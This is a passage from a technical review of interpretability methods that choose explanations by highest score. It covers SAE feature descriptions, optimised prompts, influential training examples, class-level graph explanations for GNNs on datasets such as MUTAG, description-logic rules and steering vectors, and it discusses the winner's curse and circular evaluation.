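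Using more explainers doesn't necessarily help. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object that language models both write and grade the descriptions while nobody knows the right answer. Their system compares descriptions from three explainers, grades them in three ways, and has people inspect selected features so that a classifier can sort the rest. It treats agreement between explainers as a sign of reliability, but three explainers that read the same narrow set of passages could easily agree on the same narrow description. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that explainers may share biases, so they use the three grades as a further check.

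### Searching for a prompt instead

As with photographs, a ranking can return only what the corpus contains. If a pattern occurs once in 100 million tokens, a corpus of 10 million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. In one SAE with 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features were never active in their 10 million tokens, so those features had no top-ranked text. Such gaps are the best argument for constructing text that activates the feature.

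Text is harder to optimise than an image because a program has to replace whole tokens and can't adjust them by tiny amounts. The gradient gives a rough estimate of which replacements will raise the feature's activation, and the program tries some of them and keeps the best. The result is often gibberish that mixes languages, punctuation and fragments of words.

Evolutionary prompt optimisation tries to keep the text readable. It maintains several prompts at once and changes them at random, keeping the versions that do best on

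f(t) − λC(t),

where f(t) is the feature's activation on prompt t, C(t) is how improbable the model finds the prompt's wording, on average per token, and λ sets how much that counts. Each prompt has its own λ, so the search returns a range from fluent text with modest activation to strange text with high activation. *ContextBench* (2025) provides a standard test for methods that aim for both.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, compared this method with two others and a new one they developed, using 486 SAE features from the model Gemma 2 2B. The new method builds its first prompts from words to which the model assigns high probability, then improves several groups of prompts separately so that they don't all converge on the same text. It reached a higher activation than evolutionary search on 78.6% of the features. They also used it to activate two features at once. For a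 feature about Marvel films and another about magnets, the resulting prompt included "Stark magnet", a phrase that few corpora are likely to contain.

In a small test by Cardoso and colleagues, three people, one of them an author, rated prompts for 60 features by how clearly they showed the feature's pattern. With the basic search method, which ignores fluency, prompts with higher activation got better ratings (a correlation of 0.645), and adding a penalty for improbable wording made no clear difference. Many low-scoring prompts were probably failed searches that had never found the pattern. With images, by contrast, higher activations often come with stranger and less informative inputs.

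However, the ratings don't test the main argument for the search. A prompt got top marks only if its pattern matched the corpus's top passages, so a prompt that revealed a rare pattern missing from the corpus would have scored lower. The experiment shows that the search can often recover what a ranking finds, which is useful when no ranking is available.

A model may also process such prompts differently from ordinary text. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) reports that optimised prompts consist of tokens that are rare in ordinary text, and that a simple classifier can distinguish them from natural prompts using the model's internal activations. The two kinds of prompt nevertheless led to similar outputs. Geirhos and colleagues found a comparable difference in how models process optimised and natural images.

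The search is also slow and unreliable. Each run took about 80 seconds on one graphics processor, so covering the 16,384 features of a single SAE would take about 15 days, whereas one pass through a corpus covers all the features. With the basic method, runs from the same starting prompt typically ended with activations that differed by a fifth of the corpus maximum, so a failed search is poor evidence that no better prompt exists.

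Switching to a more suitable corpus may take less effort than prompt search. When Paulo and colleagues used text closer to the SAE's training data, the share of features that never activated fell from 15% to 1%. Prompt search makes most sense for the few features that remain inactive, for combinations of features, and for a feature important enough to justify checking whether the corpus has missed something.

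### The most influential training examples

Another kind of explanation shows people the training examples that contributed most to a particular output. The candidate pool is the training data, and the score is an estimate of each example's influence. In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tested whether the examples with the highest scores are the right ones to show. They used three small language models, a pool of 86,600 training examples and 1,000 outputs to explain.

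Their test relies on gradients. Each example has a gradient, which describes how training on it would change the model. Schoenegger and Roth tried to reconstruct the gradient of the output as a weighted average of the gradients of the selected examples. The score is

‖g‖² / ‖g − ĝ‖²,

where g is the true gradient and ĝ the reconstruction. They report it in decibels, so 0 means the reconstruction is no better than an answer of zero.

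With ten examples, the most influential ones scored about −22 or −23 decibels under two common ways of estimating influence, while random examples scored −2.6 and the least influential ones −0.1. A score of −22.9 means that the squared error was nearly 200 times the squared size of the gradient. Schoenegger and Roth cite earlier research in which the top-ranked examples for influence tended to be outliers that influenced many different outputs. Similarly, the Snoop Dogg question was a top sentence for 56 neurons.

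The gap between −23 and −2.6 probably overstates how much worse the influential examples are. Because the weights must add up to one, examples with very large gradients produce a very large error. Ten examples with almost no gradient would score close to 0 without explaining anything. Schoenegger and Roth also trained the models briefly on the selected examples to see whether the original output became more likely. Among selections that scored below 0, the score was essentially unrelated to the result of this training, so random and highly influential examples are better described as similarly unhelpful.

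Ranking training examples by how many words they shared with the text being explained gave much better results than ranking them by influence. The top ten scored +22.2 decibels, and choosing from the top hundred for variety as well as rank raised this to 30.0. The same approach improved the influence-based selections by only about three decibels, which left them far below random examples.

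## Graphs chosen as the best of many generated candidates

To explain a network that classifies molecules, researchers usually generate candidate graphs, because the pattern that drives the classification may be a fragment that never occurs alone in the data. A graph neural network starts with a list of numbers for each atom, recording its element. Each layer combines an atom's list with those of the atoms bonded to it, so after three layers the list reflects atoms up to three bonds away. The network then typically averages the lists over the whole molecule and turns the average into a logit for each class.

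MUTAG is a common benchmark dataset of molecules, averaging about 18 atoms each, labeled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. Chemists associate mutations with rings of carbon atoms and with nitro groups (NO₂), in which a nitrogen atom is bonded to two oxygens. Someone who trains a network on MUTAG would like to know whether the network relies on the same patterns.

A class-level explanation is a single graph meant to show what the network looks for in a class. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *XGNN*, introduced the idea for graph networks and defined the explanation of class c as

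G* = argmax P(c | G),

where P(c | G) is the probability of class c that the network computes for graph G, and the maximum is over all graphs. Choosing by the highest score is therefore part of the definition.

### Two early searches

XGNN grows a graph from a single atom instead of following a gradient, because a bond can't be changed by tiny amounts. A second network adds one bond at a time and learns by trial and error which additions raise the class probability. It receives a penalty for giving an atom more bonds than its chemistry allows.

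Starting from a carbon atom, XGNN produced mutagenic graphs with carbon rings and nitro groups, as a chemist would expect. Many of its non-mutagenic graphs contained chlorine, which suggested that the network associates chlorine with non-mutagenic molecules. But when Yuan and colleagues tried other starting atoms, the method also produced graphs with chlorine that the network classified as mutagenic. They suggest that this may reveal a fault in the network, but it could equally mean that the few top-scoring graphs grown from carbon were a poor guide to how chlorine affects the network's classifications.

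Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, gave each possible link a probability between 0 and 1, which can change gradually, and drew a definite graph at the end. They maximised

logit of the class + μ × similarity,

where the similarity compares the network's internal representation of the graph with the average for that class in the training data, and μ sets its weight. They added the second term because the highest-scoring graph may lie outside the training data and reveal little about how the network handles real molecules. When they removed the term, the mutagenic graphs reached a much higher logit but contained no nitro groups. With the term, the graph they display for the class has five nitro groups. Those alone make up 15 atoms, nearly as many as an average molecule in MUTAG, so even the more realistic winner is an exaggeration.

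### Choosing a winner in every round

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *D4Explainer*, tried to keep the candidates realistic from the start. They randomly added and removed links in real graphs and trained a second network, the denoiser, to recover the originals. To explain a class, their algorithm then works as follows:

1. Fix the number of nodes and start from a random graph in which each possible link is present with probability one half.
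2. Use the denoiser to produce K cleaned-up versions of the graph.
3. Run the classifier on all K and keep the version with the highest probability for the class.
4. Add noise to that version, a little less than in the round before.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until T rounds are complete.

No noise remains in the last round, so the top-scoring candidate from that round becomes the explanation. Chen and colleagues use at least 20 candidates per round and at least 50 rounds, so the classifier scores at least 1,000 graphs for each explanation.

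The final graph competes directly with only 19 others, but all 20 descend from the winners of 49 earlier rounds. Gains can build up from round to round, and the added noise undoes part of each gain. The averages for the best of N independent scores therefore don't apply, whether N is 20 or 1,000.

The 1,000 candidates may also include duplicates. If all nodes are alike, there are only 156 different graphs with six nodes, so someone could score them all. Scoring every graph soon becomes impractical for larger graphs or graphs with several kinds of atom.

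The researcher also has to choose the number of nodes. Chen and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and keeping the one with the highest probability, which adds another round of selection. In their molecule experiments, the average probability was 0.832 with six nodes, 0.856 with seven and 0.920 with eight.

### What more candidates did to the score

Chen and colleagues varied K and T to test how sensitive the method was to them, and their results also serve as an experiment on the size of the candidate pool. Each figure below is an average over 100 generated explanations. The dataset they call Mutag contains 4,337 molecules, averaging 30 atoms each, and is larger than the separate dataset named MUTAG. Each graph in BA-3Motif contains one of three artificial shapes, which the network has to identify. In Tree-Cycle, the network has to tell whether a node belongs to a ring or to the tree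 that the ring is attached to.

| Candidates per round (K) | Rounds (T) | Graphs scored | Mutag | BA-3Motif | Tree-Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 0.799 | 0.899 | 0.987 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.812 | 0.967 | 0.994 |
| 30 | 50 | 1,500 | 0.823 | 0.972 | 0.997 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.524 | 0.798 | 0.991 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.832 | 0.997 | 0.992 |

With 50 rounds, the class probability rises with K on every dataset. The rise on Tree-Cycle is tiny in absolute terms because the scores are already close to 1, but the remaining gap to 1 shrinks by 77%, compared with 12% on Mutag.

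The Mutag gain of 0.024 may be due to chance. Chen and colleagues give no margins of error, and if the probabilities of individual graphs had a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between two averages of 100 graphs each would have a standard error of about 0.028. The effect of increasing the number of rounds, T, is much clearer on Mutag, at least from 10 to 50. But T also changes how gradually the algorithm removes the noise, so only varying K isolates the effect of having more candidates to choose from.

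Chen and colleagues conclude that more candidates help to produce a good explanation in fewer steps. The table can't show this, because it measures quality by the same probability that the algorithm maximises. The top score rises with the number of candidates, even if the extra ones score highest because of peculiarities unrelated to the class.

The only other measure in the sensitivity analysis is density, the number of links relative to the square of the number of nodes. On Mutag it fell from 0.314 to 0.287 as K rose from 10 to 30, so the selected graphs had fewer links for their size, but density doesn't measure whether those links were the right ones. For Tree-Cycle, counting how many of the 100 graphs contained a ring at each value of K would have been a direct test.

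### Grading with the score that made the choice

Early work on graph explanations has this circularity. Wang and Shen followed XGNN in using class probability as their quantitative measure, because both methods aim to maximise the class score. On MUTAG, their graphs averaged 1.000 for both classes, and XGNN's averaged 0.986 and 0.991. This fairly compares how well the two methods search for high-scoring graphs. But a method that searched harder would score higher even if its graphs were stranger, so the comparison doesn't show which method's graphs give a better idea of how the network treats molecules.

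Wang and Shen also defend the measure by arguing that if the probability is close to 1, the graph must contain features that distinguish the class. They make this argument about an artificial dataset in which the colour of each link should be the mixture of the colours at its two ends. A graph is "consistent" if every link follows this rule. Their check with 1,000 random graphs per dataset shows where the argument works and where it fails.

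| Class | GNNInterpreter's graphs | Random graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Mutagenic (MUTAG) | 1.000 | 0.068 |
| Non-mutagenic (MUTAG) | 1.000 | 0.932 |
| Consistent colours | 0.968 | 0.017 |
| Inconsistent colours | 1.000 | 0.983 |

A score of 1.000 is informative for the mutagenic class, because a random graph hardly ever gets one, but it provides almost no information for the non-mutagenic class. The random graphs' scores for the non-mutagenic class have a standard deviation of 0.251, almost exactly what you would expect if 93% of them scored 1 and the rest scored 0. A researcher who picked one random graph would therefore probably get a near-perfect score.

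Wang and Shen noticed that the graph they generated for the non-mutagenic class contained no special pattern, and they suspected that the network predicts this class by default. If so, the class has no characteristic graph, and any single top-scoring graph will suggest a pattern that doesn't exist.

A high score can also come from a pattern that only partly matches the intended one. In another artificial dataset, the class depends on which small coloured shape a graph contains. For the shape called House-X, the winning graph scored 1 but didn't match the true shape. Wang and Shen guessed from this graph that the network checks only the number and colours of each coloured node's neighbours. They then drew eight wrong shapes that satisfy this rule and attached each to the same 5,000 graphs.

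The network classified between 2,749 and 4,403 of the 5,000 graphs as House-X, depending on the wrong shape, compared with 4,990 for the true one. This tests the explanation's fidelity by using it as a rule to predict the network's behaviour on graphs that played no part in choosing the explanation. Unlike the winning graph's own score, such a test can show that the explanation is wrong. For a second class, seven wrong shapes satisfied a similar rule. Six got an average probability of about 0.6, but the seventh got only 0.0004, so that rule was incomplete.

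### Whether realistic candidates solve the problem

Chen and colleagues would reply that their winner comes from a pool of plausible graphs. If the denoiser has learned what real graphs look like, the search can't pick a bizarre graph that happens to score highly on the classifier. This is a reasonable defence against the worst cases, though its strength depends on how realistic the winners are. It doesn't remove the selection bias, since the winner can still be an extreme example of a plausible graph.

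The similarity measurements in the D4Explainer paper don't show whether its class-level graphs are realistic, because they cover counterfactual graphs, another kind of explanation the method produces. A counterfactual graph is a real graph altered as little as possible so that the classifier changes its answer. Chen and colleagues compared such graphs with real ones on several structural statistics, and D4Explainer's came closest overall on three of the four datasets. But a graph that starts out real and changes in only a few links ought to look realistic, whereas a class-level graph starts from random links and goes through 50 rounds of selection for its score.

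Das and Heindorf (2025), in *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features*, later measured the class-level graphs themselves. On MUTAG, D4Explainer's graphs were much closer to real molecules than those of XGNN and GNNInterpreter in how often two neighbours of a node are also linked to each other, with a distance of 0.033 compared with 0.853 and 1.002. But they were further away in the number of links per node, at 0.603 compared with 0.216 and 0.240. Training on real graphs evidently made the winning graphs more realistic on the first measure but not on the second. The papers on these methods call unrealistic winners out-of-distribution graphs and don't mention a winner's curse.

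### Filtering by shape

Yue, Qu and Gan (2025) state in *GIN-Graph* that a high probability is not enough to identify a useful graph. They show two useless graphs for MUTAG's non-mutagenic class, one with nearly every possible link and one with its atoms almost in a line. The network gave both a probability of nearly 100%, and both scored above 0.9 on the similarity measure that Wang and Shen added as a safeguard.

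Their remedy is to look at x, the number of links divided by the number of nodes. In real non-mutagenic molecules, x has a mean μ of 1.12 and a standard deviation σ of 0.044. GIN-Graph rejects any graph more than three standard deviations from the mean and gives the others a validation score,

v = (s × p × d)^(1/3), with d = exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²),

where s is the similarity and p the class probability. Because the score multiplies its three parts, a graph can't make up for a very low value on one with high values on the others. A chain of ten atoms has nine links, so x is 0.9 and the filter rejects it. Even with perfect similarity and probability, it would score only about 0.02.

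The filter can give good explanations low scores because it compares fragments with whole molecules. A single ring has as many links as atoms, so x is 1 and its validation score can't exceed 0.29, however well it represents what the network has learned. Similarly, Yue and colleagues judged GIN-Graph's explanations acceptable by eye for two classes of an artificial dataset, but the ten best validation scores for those classes averaged only 0.007 and 0.004.

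GIN-Graph did better than GNNInterpreter on most other classes, but the size of its lead depended on how many of the best graphs Yue and colleagues counted. For mutagenic molecules, the ten best graphs averaged 0.984 for GIN-Graph and 0.912 for GNNInterpreter. The hundred best averaged 0.876 and 0.417, so comparing only the ten best would have hidden most of the difference between the methods.

The validation score is only partly independent of the search, because it includes the class probability and GIN-Graph is trained to produce graphs that have a high class probability and resemble real ones. Yue and colleagues also chose the displayed graphs by eye, using what they knew about the datasets. This favours graphs that match the known answer, whether or not the method usually produces them.

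In another experiment, Yue and colleagues used a network trained to recognise small shapes attached to larger graphs. When they removed the shapes from the graphs, its accuracy on the four classes fell from over 99% to almost zero, so the network clearly needs the shapes. Yet they infer from their attempts to trim graphs down to the essentials that the shapes alone are not the graphs with the highest probability. If they are right, explaining a class by its highest-probability graph would miss the concept even if the search were perfect.

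### Checking for a known pattern

In artificial datasets, researchers know which pattern defines each class, so they can check whether the highest-scoring graph contains it. Das and Heindorf did this for their own method, DiGNNExplainer, and for three earlier ones. Their method generates up to 1,536 graphs, discards those with links that the dataset doesn't allow, and keeps the highest-scoring graph for each class. Although the method selects graphs by score, Das and Heindorf grade the selected graphs partly by the share of known patterns they contain. The table gives their results on BA-3Motif.

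| Method | Class probability | Known patterns found |
|---|---|---|
| D4Explainer | 0.666 | 0.213 |
| GNNInterpreter | 0.485 | 0.453 |
| DiGNNExplainer | 0.432 | 0.639 |
| XGNN | 0.333 | 0.296 |

The method with the highest probability found the fewest patterns. Das and Heindorf say that their classifier for the artificial datasets is heavily biased towards one class, so the table is a poor guide to how good the methods are in general. But it does show that the two measures can rank methods very differently.

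On IMDB, a dataset of films, the graphs with the highest average probability also contained few of the patterns. When Das and Heindorf replaced their generator with an older type, the chosen graphs averaged a probability of 0.999, the highest in that comparison, but contained only 36% of the patterns. With their own generator and all the dataset's features, the chosen graphs averaged 0.955 and contained 89% of the patterns. This result is less certain than a test with built-in patterns, because they had to infer the IMDB patterns from closely connected groups in the data.

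Hu, Fan and Li (2026), in *DGPExplainer*, extended the comparison to graphs that change over time. They built an artificial dataset in which a wheel, a house and a grid appear one after another, and the order determines the class. An explanation is a sequence of three graphs. They measured how often the network assigned the explanation to the intended class and what share of the sequence matched a true pattern (the hit rate). They adapted XGNN and GNNInterpreter to sequences and ran every method ten times.

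| Method | Intended class | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| XGNN, adapted | 46.7% | 14.2% |
| GNNInterpreter, adapted | 78.7% | 27.8% |
| DGPExplainer | 93.3% | 93.3% |

GNNInterpreter is a respectable second when judged by the network's output alone, but its hit rate is much worse. This is partly because Hu and colleagues counted any graph with more than 30 links as a miss, and GNNInterpreter's graphs averaged 35. The rule is fair because a ten-node graph has only 45 possible links, so one with 35 would contain almost any shape by chance.

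For one class, the adapted XGNN produced an empty graph. Hu and colleagues explain that the network gives this class its highest probability when the graph is empty. The result therefore met the definition, even though it contained none of the three shapes.

DGPExplainer also uses the network's output to pick its final sequence from several candidates. It avoids such results mainly because it builds the candidates from pieces of real graphs that mattered to the network's predictions. Its remaining weakness is that it shows only one chosen sequence per class. One of the four classes has three valid orders, so one sequence per class can cover at most four of the dataset's six orders (67%). DGPExplainer covered 62%.

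A known pattern is a good test of an explanation only if the network has learned that pattern. The House-X network also responded to wrong shapes, so an accurate explanation of it could fail a test based on the true shape. A low hit rate may result from a bad explanation or a bad network, and distinguishing the two requires an experiment like Wang and Shen's.

### When nobody knows the answer

Selecting graphs by a network's score can also reduce their actual error. In *Generating Graphs for a Reason*, Teufel, Binz and Friederich (2026) generated graphs with a requested property by developing 16 candidates in parallel and repeatedly dropping those that a second network rated poorly. On artificial graphs whose true values they could calculate, this selection cut the average error from 0.148 to 0.026. It also reduced the share of distinct graphs from 100% to 81%. The selection may have worked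 partly because they asked for a particular value instead of the highest possible one.

Teufel and colleagues had no way to calculate whether a molecule causes mutations. Their network classified 76% of molecules outside its training data correctly, and some of the generated molecules looked chemically sensible for the requested class. But they warn that a sensible-looking molecule could just as well be one the network has misclassified. To find out, someone would have to make the molecule and test it on bacteria.

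## Logical descriptions chosen by a graph network's score

A logical description states a rule that a researcher can apply to thousands of ordinary nodes, counting how often it agrees with the network, whereas a single top-scoring graph is only an example from which the viewer has to guess the rule. *Utilizing Description Logics for Global Explanations of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (Köhler and Heindorf, 2024) compares choosing a description by the network's score with choosing it by fidelity, which is this rate of agreement. The study is small and dated, but its results are unusually clear because Köhler and Heindorf built the right answer into the data.

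### The task

The descriptions, called class expressions, come from description logic, a family of formal languages for defining categories. An example is "a B node linked to an A node and to a C node". The simple version in this study can express "and" and "is linked to some", but not "or", "not" or "at least two".

The data consist of a random graph of 10,000 nodes with 1,000 small "houses" attached to it. Each house has an A node at the top, two B nodes in the middle and two C nodes at the bottom, with six links between them. One more link joins the house to the random graph, where 20% of nodes are A, 20% B, 20% C and 40% D. A B node has label 1 if it belongs to a house and label 0 if it doesn't. Each label has about 2,000 B nodes.

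Köhler and Heindorf trained a two-layer network to predict these labels, and it was right about 97% of the time. They also wrote three true descriptions of a B node in a house. The shortest is "a B node linked to an A node, a C node, and a B node that is itself linked to a C node".

### Two searches

A network scores nodes in graphs and can't score a description directly. The program therefore built 100 random graphs for each description, each containing a node that fits it, and ran the network on that node. The graphs differ because the program sometimes creates a new node for a condition and sometimes reuses an existing one. It then reduced the 100 scores to one number and subtracted 0.5 for every node the description mentions, to discourage long descriptions. (The printed pseudocode adds this amount, which is probably a slip.)

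The search is a beam search, which keeps a long list of candidates and improves them in rounds:

1. Start with 10,000 descriptions, each of a B node linked to one node of a random type.
2. Copy every description and add one more linked node to the copy.
3. Keep the best 10,000 of the 20,000.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until ten rounds are complete.

Only four different starting descriptions are possible, so the list begins with thousands of duplicates. Even so, the program scores about 100,000 altered descriptions on about ten million graphs.

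Köhler and Heindorf mention both the maximum and the mean as ways to combine the 100 scores, but don't say which one they used in the search. With the maximum, the program picks the highest-scoring graph for each description, then the description whose best graph scored highest, so one extraordinary graph in a hundred is enough for a description to be chosen. With the mean, the program selects only among descriptions.

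The rival search, which needs no artificial graphs, kept the descriptions with the highest fidelity on a separate set of 15,000 nodes. Fidelity is the share of nodes for which a description gives the same yes-or-no answer as the network.

### What each search found

The table gives the top three descriptions from each search and the three true ones. Köhler and Heindorf measured fidelity again on fresh data. Explanation accuracy is the number of house nodes a description matches, divided by the sum of the house nodes it matches, the house nodes it misses and any conditions that fall outside the house. The network score is the highest score among the graphs built for each description.

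| Description | Fidelity | Explanation accuracy | Network score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best by network score | 0.50 | 0.45 | 12.52 |
| Second by network score | 0.50 | 0.63 | 12.39 |
| Third by network score | 0.51 | 0.63 | 11.89 |
| Best by fidelity | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Second by fidelity | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Third by fidelity | 0.97 | 1.00 | 2.67 |
| True, shortest | 0.93 | 1.00 | −1.91 |
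| True, medium | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| True, longest | 0.96 | 1.00 | 2.35 |

A fidelity of 0.50 is about what chance would give. Half of the B nodes are in houses, and the network is accurate enough to give label 1 to about half of them. A description that fitted no node at all would therefore agree with the network on the other half. (The figure evidently covers only B nodes. Over all 15,000 nodes, such an empty description would reach about 0.87.)

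All three descriptions chosen by network score require a link to a D node, but houses contain no D nodes. Each house has only one link to the rest of the graph, and 40% of the nodes it could reach are D, so at most about a fifth of the B nodes in houses can have a D neighbour. So the descriptions miss at least about four fifths of the nodes they are supposed to describe.

Each search did best on the measure it maximised, which by itself proves little. Explanation accuracy is the fairer comparison because neither search used it, and the descriptions chosen by fidelity scored perfectly on it. This comparison assumes that the network learned to recognise houses. The true descriptions predict its answers 93% to 96% of the time, so it had at least come close.

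Choosing the description with the highest fidelity also produces a winner's curse, though a small one here. With about 4,000 B nodes, a fidelity of 0.97 has a standard error of about 0.003. Even among 100,000 equally good descriptions, the highest measured fidelity would exceed the true value by only about 0.01.

### Luck or a score that runs away

Some of the winning score could come from luck in the random graphs. Suppose 1,000 descriptions are equally good, and their graphs score 2 on average with a standard deviation of 1. If the program scores each description by the maximum over 100 graphs, the winner has the best of 100,000 graphs and scores about 6.4. If it uses the mean of the 100 graphs instead, each description's score has a standard deviation of only 0.1 and the winner scores about 2.3, so averaging removes nearly all of the overestimate.

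Using the mean instead of the maximum can't help if the network overrates every graph of a certain kind. Suppose graphs with a D neighbour score 10 on average and other graphs score 2, with the same spread. Switching to the mean lowers the scores of both kinds by about 2.5 points, so the D graphs keep their lead of 8. Choosing the top score still exploits a consistent error, and using more graphs per description would only measure the wrong preference more precisely.

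The results look much more like exploitation. One clue is that the second and third winners mean the same thing. In this logic, a single A node can satisfy two conditions that each require an A neighbour, so repeated conditions add nothing, and the two descriptions are identical once the repeats are removed. Their network scores still differ by 0.5 because the repeats change which graphs the program builds, and chance in how the graphs are drawn may add to the difference. Their fidelities should also be equal but differ by 0.01, which Köhler and Heindorf don't explain. The difference in network scores is much smaller than the gap of more than nine points between these winners and every description in the other two groups. However, one pair is weak evidence, especially when both descriptions were picked for their high scores.

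The lengths of the winning descriptions also suggest that the score was still rising when the search stopped. A description starts with two nodes and gains at most one per round, so it can't mention more than 12. Two of the three winners mention 12 and the other mentions 11. These lengths would be less surprising if the program added 0.5 to the score per node, as the pseudocode has it. But even subtracting 0.5 per node is too small a penalty to keep descriptions short. The top winner mentions four more nodes than the longest true description, which lowers its score by two points against a lead of ten.

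Networks are known to behave this way on unfamiliar inputs. Many use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, a 2020 paper, shows that outside the range of the training data, the output of a simple ReLU network soon becomes a straight line in any direction away from the origin. If that line slopes upwards, the score keeps rising as the search moves further out. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) found that such classifiers are almost always highly confident about inputs far from their training data.

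Köhler and Heindorf don't specify how the network combined the values of neighbouring nodes, which determines whether the score in this experiment could rise without limit. If it added them, each extra neighbour could raise the score further. If it averaged them within each type, the score would have a ceiling, because every node carries the same input number and only a limited number of combinations exist. That ceiling could still be far above the score of any real node.

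The artificial graphs differ from the training data even when the description is true. Nearly every node in the training data has at least two links, while a graph built from a short description usually contains nodes with only one. This may be why the shortest true description scored −1.91 on a network that recognises real houses well. A score on such a graph, high or low, is weak evidence about whether the description is true.

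### The link that shouldn't have helped

Köhler and Heindorf tested the top graph by removing one type of link at a time. They expected the score to fall when they removed links that occur in houses and to rise when they removed the others. No removal raised the score, and removing the links between B and D nodes, which never occur in a house, caused the largest fall, from 12.52 to 5.87. Removing A–B links lowered the score to 7.75, B–B links to 8.08 and B–C links to 9.91.

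They conclude that the network learned spurious correlations, patterns that go with the label in the data without defining it. That is an odd name for this case, because most B nodes outside the houses have a D neighbour and few inside do, so in the training data a D neighbour is evidence against label 1. A network that had learned this correlation would have lowered the score for a D neighbour. Bad extrapolation seems more likely, though the test can't settle it. Cutting the link to a D node also cuts off everything behind that node, and *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) points out that removing parts of a graph produces inputs unlike the training data.

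A better test would be to train the network again from a different random start and repeat the search. If the new winners also had D neighbours, the error would come from the task or the type of network. If they had some other oddity, the error would be specific to each trained network.

### What choosing by fidelity changes

Köhler and Heindorf think that maximising fidelity explains a model's general behaviour, while maximising the model's output finds outliers. They say the highest outputs may come from an unrepresentative subset, though they don't use the term "winner's curse". They still consider the score-based search useful for debugging, because it can find peaks outside the training data that no existing node would reveal.

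The comparison shows convincingly which search worked better here, but not why, because the two searches differ in three ways. Fidelity uses real nodes instead of artificial graphs. It counts the nodes that a description excludes as well as those that fit it. It also uses only the network's predicted label, so a score of 12 counts the same as one just high enough for label 1. Choosing by the average score over real nodes that fit a description would have separated the effect of the first difference from that of the other two. I expect this would avoid the strangest winners but still favour narrow descriptions of the network's most confident cases.

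Fidelity has weaknesses of its own. Three different descriptions tied at 0.97, so their scores didn't show which was closest to what the network computes. Fidelity is also misleading for rare labels, because if only 1% of nodes had label 1, a description that fitted nothing would score 0.99. It also depends on the dataset, so it can't show how the network treats a structure that the dataset lacks.

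The evidence comes from one artificial dataset and one type of network. The logic is also too simple for many real rules. Köhler and Heindorf give the example of a nitrogen atom that counts towards a molecule being mutagenic if it is bonded to two oxygens or to two hydrogens. This rule needs an "or", which the logic lacks. They left richer descriptions to future work.

### Later work on logical explanations

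High fidelity is of little use if it was measured on something other than the explanation people see. In *LogicXGNN*, Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) criticise methods that compute fidelity on abstract internal concepts, then illustrate each concept with a representative graph. One such method, GraphTrail, had a reported fidelity of 66% on a dataset of mutagenic molecules, but none of the graphs it displayed was chemically valid or matched a molecule in the data. Class expressions avoid this problem because the rule used to measure fidelity is also the explanation.

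Geng and colleagues build their rules from neighbourhoods that occur in the training graphs and measure fidelity on the final rules. In a small example, the final rule is that a graph belongs to class 1 if some node has exactly two links. They report that their method improves this stricter fidelity by more than 20% on average over earlier methods.

Heindorf later went back to choosing by score in DiGNNExplainer, though Das and Heindorf warn that graphs that would never occur in practice can get high scores.

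Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, prove that rules are sound instead of searching for a high score. They call a rule sound if the network predicts the label whenever the rule's conditions hold, in any possible dataset. They list Köhler and Heindorf's method among those that don't guarantee this.

Their proof covers networks that average over neighbours and have no negative weights. For simple rules about a node's own properties and the types of link it has, they build the minimal graph that meets the rule's conditions. Adding to that graph can't lower the network's score, so if the network predicts the label there, it predicts it on every graph that meets the conditions. This method therefore tests a description on its least favourable graph, instead of taking the maximum score over 100 graphs.

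The guarantee requires banning negative weights, which cut accuracy from 97.1% to 91.5% on LUBM, an artificial dataset about universities, but raised it on three standard benchmarks. On one of those, WN18RRv1, Morris and Horrocks checked all 360,448 possible rules and found no sound ones, even though the network was right 95.5% of the time. On LUBM they found about 12 sound rules on average, including the rule that everything is a publication. The network had learned this rule because publications in that dataset have no incoming links.

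## Choosing the best steering vector, strength or output

A top-scoring text or a logical rule describes what a network responds to. Steering tests what a direction inside the network causes. A researcher picks a layer, takes the activations h at some point in the text, and replaces them with

h + αv,

where v is the steering vector and α is its strength. If the model then talks about weddings whatever the prompt, researchers say that v carries the concept of weddings. The vector may be the direction of an SAE feature, or the average activation on texts about weddings minus the average on other texts. Ferrando and colleagues labelled visual features with the same kind of intervention.

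Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that steering, because it is a causal experiment, avoids the illusion found in BERT, where a neuron's meaning seemed to change with the dataset. They think a successful steering result would confirm what a feature really represents. This argument is good for a vector chosen in advance but weaker for the best of many vectors, because a long enough search can produce a success on a few prompts even if none of the vectors works reliably.

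The search matters more for some claims than for others. One wedding-filled reply is some evidence that the vector can produce such replies, though the unsteered model may occasionally mention weddings too. The claim that the vector carries the concept is a prediction about new prompts, and the prompts used to choose the vector are a biased test of it.

### A search for a wedding vector

*Experiments in Evaluating Steering Vectors*, a forum post, describes a small search of this kind. ChatGPT generated pairs of phrases, and the difference between the activations for the two phrases in each pair became a steering vector for GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Each vector's score was the probability that GPT-3 assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the steered model's text mentioned weddings. Every vector had the same strength, so the search compared only the phrases.

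One of the best vectors came from "Wedding Planning Adventures" minus "Adventures in self-discovery". "Wedding traditions I love" did much worse, although nothing in the two wedding phrases suggests why. The model splits text into tokens, and the subtraction works position by position, so "edd" from "Wedding" is paired with "ventures" from "Adventures". The post concludes that aligning the tokens may not matter.

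A reader replied that this is unsurprising because the subtraction uses activations from several layers into the model. By then, the model may have gathered the meaning of the whole phrase at one position, making the other positions irrelevant. This plausibly explains how a misaligned pair can work at all, but not why this pair worked better than the others. The difference might be due to chance, since one of several similar phrases has to score highest, and a good fit with the few prompts used would be enough.

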